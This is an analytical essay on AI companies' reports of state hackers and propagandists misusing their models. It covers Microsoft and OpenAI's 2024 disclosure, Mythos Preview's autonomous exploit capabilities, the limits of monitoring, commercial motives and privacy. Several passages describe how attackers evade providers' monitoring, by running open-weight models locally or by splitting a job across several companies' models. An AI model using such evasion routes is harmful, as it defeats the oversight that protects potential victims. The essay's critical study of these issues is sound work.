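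Hackers have always searched for unknown flaws and changed their malware after antivirus firms caught it, so in broad terms none of this is new. But the change in speed matters a great deal to defenders. A new detection rule used to slow a spying operation down because skilled people had to spend time rebuilding its tools. If an agent can do that unattended, the rule causes a much shorter delay. Microsoft's observation is still broadly true, but it is less reassuring than it seemed in 2024.

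### What newer models can do

OpenAI's claim that its models offered hackers only limited capabilities does not hold for current models. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested them since 2023. By spring 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos Preview, which could attack vulnerable networks in several stages and find and exploit flaws by itself, work that would have taken human professionals days.

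Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could use the model to secure their own software.

One of AISI's tests simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. No earlier model had finished it. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, though, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

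Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, the skill at which OpenAI's experts had found GPT-4 particularly weak. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months.

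Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

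The benchmarks measure what a model can do, but how much it helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker could already do. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the leading signals intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes finding and exploiting flaws cheaper. That is a fair objection to treating every benchmark gain as a new power for Russia or China, but it applies much less to criminals and amateurs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users were no longer distinguished by technical skill but by how well they organised the models' work.

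Attackers have not needed the strongest models either. All the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos.

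## How outsiders have judged the report and others like it

Readers had to trust Microsoft and OpenAI on the central finding of the February 2024 report. Other security firms had followed the five groups for years, so anyone could confirm that Emerald Sleet exists and spies on North Korea experts. But only the two companies had seen the evidence that it held OpenAI accounts and knew what it had typed.

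### What readers could check

The posts contain no prompts and no *indicators*, such as email or network addresses, that another company could use to look for the same users. The companies also withheld the number of accounts and the volume of activity, so readers can't tell whether Salmon Typhoon asked a few dozen questions in 2023 or many thousands.

China rejected the accusation. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said China opposed "groundless smears and accusations" and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management. Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately respond. Liu's denial was very general, but the posts contained few specifics that Liu could have answered.

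The companies probably had good reasons to withhold some of the detail. The hackers could have used a published list of network addresses to see which of their servers Microsoft had recognised, and then replaced them. Such a list would have been most useful to other AI companies, and Microsoft could send it to them privately. Publishing the prompts might also have shown hackers which requests had attracted attention.

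These reasons don't apply to the number of accounts. A group can find out which of its accounts still work by trying to log in, and it would learn even less from a single total for all five groups. Readers would have learned much more from the total, because the finding of limited help is stronger if the companies watched hundreds of accounts than if they found six.

### What the companies could not see

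The search began with servers that Microsoft already knew about, and it covered only models that Microsoft or OpenAI owned. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that the report probably captured only "a slice" of what foreign hackers were trying. If Fancy Bear was willing to use a service that an American company could watch, it was probably also trying open models (now usually called open-weight models), which are harder to monitor because anyone can download and run them privately. CyberScoop also gave the companies some credit for managing to link queries to well-known hacking groups at all.

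All five groups work for governments at odds with the United States. This may reflect who attacks Microsoft's customers, but an American company might also be slower to name an ally's spies. Microsoft's weather-themed names for hacking groups include words for South Korea and Turkey, so it does track groups from friendly countries. It said it chose the five as the sample that best represented the techniques the industry would need to track, but it did not report whether any group from a friendly country had used the models.

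Outsiders' view of how attackers use AI could get worse. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis published on Substack, compares six sources of information on this use: tests of models, defenders' own use of AI to find flaws, public hacking tools, criminal forums, forensic work after a break-in, and AI companies' logs. It rates the logs as the clearest and most detailed source because they record exactly what an attacker asked for. Forensic investigators have to infer this from leftover malware or from commands that arrive faster than a person could type them. Often only the victim and the firm it hires see those traces, and the analysis cites a US Justice Department figure that victims report 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

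The author expects attackers to leave commercial services if open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Much of the activity in the 2024 report already doesn't need them, since a downloaded model can now write a basic script or translate a technical paper. Attackers can also divide a job among several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of it.

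Genians found evidence of North Korean hackers experimenting with models on their own machines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the people it caught increasingly appeared to use several models. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. Yet some Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, even though China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally. OpenAI wrote in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it could not determine why.

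OpenAI has also found cases in other ways. A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A search that starts from a scam message can find people who are not on any list of known hackers, which Microsoft's 2024 method could not easily do. But the public still depends on companies that, as the Substack analysis notes, share their findings only when it is in their interest. The analysis calls for governments to set up an exchange that would combine evidence from AI companies, cloud providers and others.

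### Commercial motives

Microsoft had an obvious interest because it sells security software. In the Associated Press story by Bajak, Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why companies didn't build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". This is a fair complaint about Microsoft's business, but more secure models would not have prevented most of what the report describes, because a model can't sensibly refuse to fix a script on the chance that the person asking is a spy.

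Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, said bad actors were of course using language models, since "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Bajak placed the remark next to a broader criticism that OpenAI and its competitors had released their chatbots irresponsibly fast and had treated security largely as an afterthought. On that view, the companies were reporting a consequence of their own choices. They could still close the hackers' accounts because they had kept GPT-4 on servers they controlled, which isn't possible with a model the hackers have downloaded.

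Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, later defended this kind of report while conceding that it is marketing. According to its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, lack of trust holds businesses back from adopting AI, and a disclosure report lets an AI company show that it detected and stopped an abuse. But Forrester argued that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, so security teams that dismiss the reports as hype lose that information and may be less prepared. It also expected each report to put pressure on other AI companies to publish their own.

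Forrester thought some critics were wrong to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the standards of the best security firms, because security is not their main business. That defence doesn't apply to Microsoft, which Forrester cited as an example of the higher standard. Microsoft knew what security analysts expect in a report on a hacking group.

### OpenAI's report on data centres

OpenAI had a more direct stake in its June 2026 report on Chinese attempts to influence American debates about AI. The company needs enormous data centres, and 71% of Americans oppose building them in their communities, according to a Gallup poll cited in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Some investors and politicians had begun to claim that China was behind the opposition. Five days before OpenAI published its report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described pro-AI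 groups making this argument. Opponents of data centres replied that the industry was using China as a "bogeyman".

OpenAI reported two sets of accounts, both probably from China. The first probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The second set criticised American tariffs. OpenAI linked it to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, so the company was also investigating an attack on itself. Neither campaign seemed to attract much genuine engagement.

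Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report fitted what the industry was already saying. Readers in Washington were also receptive. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, accepted the findings in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) and called data centres "a ripe topic for foreign interference". In *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Congressman John Moolenaar acknowledged that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres but accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting America's openness.

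Independent researchers were more sceptical of the wider theory. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a group at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR in the story that WNYC carried, "We haven't found much." He said China's bots rarely discussed data centres and its state media seemed keener to promote Chinese ones. Graphika, a social media analysis firm, had followed opposition to data centres for a year and found that Americans were leading it, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika found no organised foreign activity apart from a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

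None of this contradicts OpenAI's findings. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the Chinese campaign had succeeded. If anything, the findings weaken the theory that China created the opposition, since they describe a small operation that few people seem to have noticed. OpenAI's own interest shows more in what it chose to emphasize. It devoted a report to two campaigns that had largely failed, and described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". It justified the report by saying that the posts revealed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. That is a reasonable ground for publishing, but a reader who saw only the title could easily have imagined a much larger operation.

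In August X provided some support for OpenAI's account. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that X identified a network of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Their posts included cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense, according to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Secretly Fueling America's Data Center Rage?*. These accounts were about 0.1% of the network, which fits Linvill's impression that China's bots have other priorities. X is not a neutral observer either, because it shares an owner with the AI developer xAI.

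### Privacy

Bruce Schneier accused Microsoft and OpenAI of "spying" on chatbot sessions, though he assumed that the terms of service allowed it. Some readers of his blog, Schneier on Security, objected to the word "spying", and one compared the monitoring to an email provider's spam filter.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan answered such objections in June 2024, in the essay on Schneier on Security that compares privacy to overfishing. In 1995 the scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries researchers judged the decline in fish against the stocks they remembered from the start of their careers. Each decline looked modest, so they missed the size of the total loss. Schneier and Raghavan argued that the same thing had happened to privacy. Software once ran on a person's own computer, but most of it now sends usage data back to its maker, and people have come to see this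 as normal. In the United States this can also weaken their legal protection, because the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to what people can reasonably expect. Schneier and Raghavan wanted regulators to work out what a healthy system would look like instead of measuring each new practice against the last.

The essay explains well why "everyone does it" is a poor defence, but not how a company should catch spies without looking at what they type. Microsoft's approach was one of the less intrusive options, because a search that begins with a known server need not involve anyone else's chats. Looking for suspicious behaviour across a whole service can reveal unknown hackers, but it means scanning ordinary users too.

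The demand for more evidence also conflicts with users' privacy. OpenAI could describe the data centre campaign in detail largely because its investigators had seen what the users typed and uploaded, including work reports on how to avoid detection by Facebook. Few people will mind this loss of privacy for a propaganda team, but disclosure reports describe the cases in which a company's suspicions were correct, so they don't show how often investigators read the chats of people who had done nothing wrong.

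### How OpenAI's reports have changed

After its short February 2024 post, OpenAI often collected many cases in one long document. In the summer of 2026 it began publishing cases separately, and it reissued the data centre case on its own page, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026).

The newer reports can give outsiders much more to check. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), OpenAI described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on the site came from elsewhere on the internet. Three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute had written one of them, on migration, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI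 linked to the original so readers could compare the two. It also said it could not explain the role of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

Readers still had to trust OpenAI's claim that the accounts came from Russia. Propaganda is also much easier to document in this way than espionage, because propagandists publish their work, whereas Emerald Sleet sent its emails privately to people who had good reason not to share them.

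OpenAI's recent reports on propaganda also include a section on impact. They rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign spreads. Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution before joining OpenAI. Category One campaigns stay on one platform and do not spread beyond their own accounts, while Category Three campaigns use several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

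| OpenAI's report | Campaign | Probable origin | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Posts against American tariffs | China | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | 3 (lower end) |
| October 2026 | False research centre in Latin America | Russia | 5 |
| October 2026 | Articles by invented journalists | Iran | 4 |

Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that the two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* were the first the company had rated as high-impact. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explained that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. Such reports are weak evidence of impact unless something else confirms them, because people have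 an obvious reason to exaggerate to a boss. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names, which is easier to verify because the articles were public.

The Breakout Scale would be little use for the activity that Microsoft and OpenAI described in 2024, because it measures how far a message spreads, and a spear-phishing campaign can succeed with a single reply. A comparable scale for hackers would have to measure things like how many organisations they broke into and how much data they took. An AI company may not know either figure unless the victims or a security firm share what they found.
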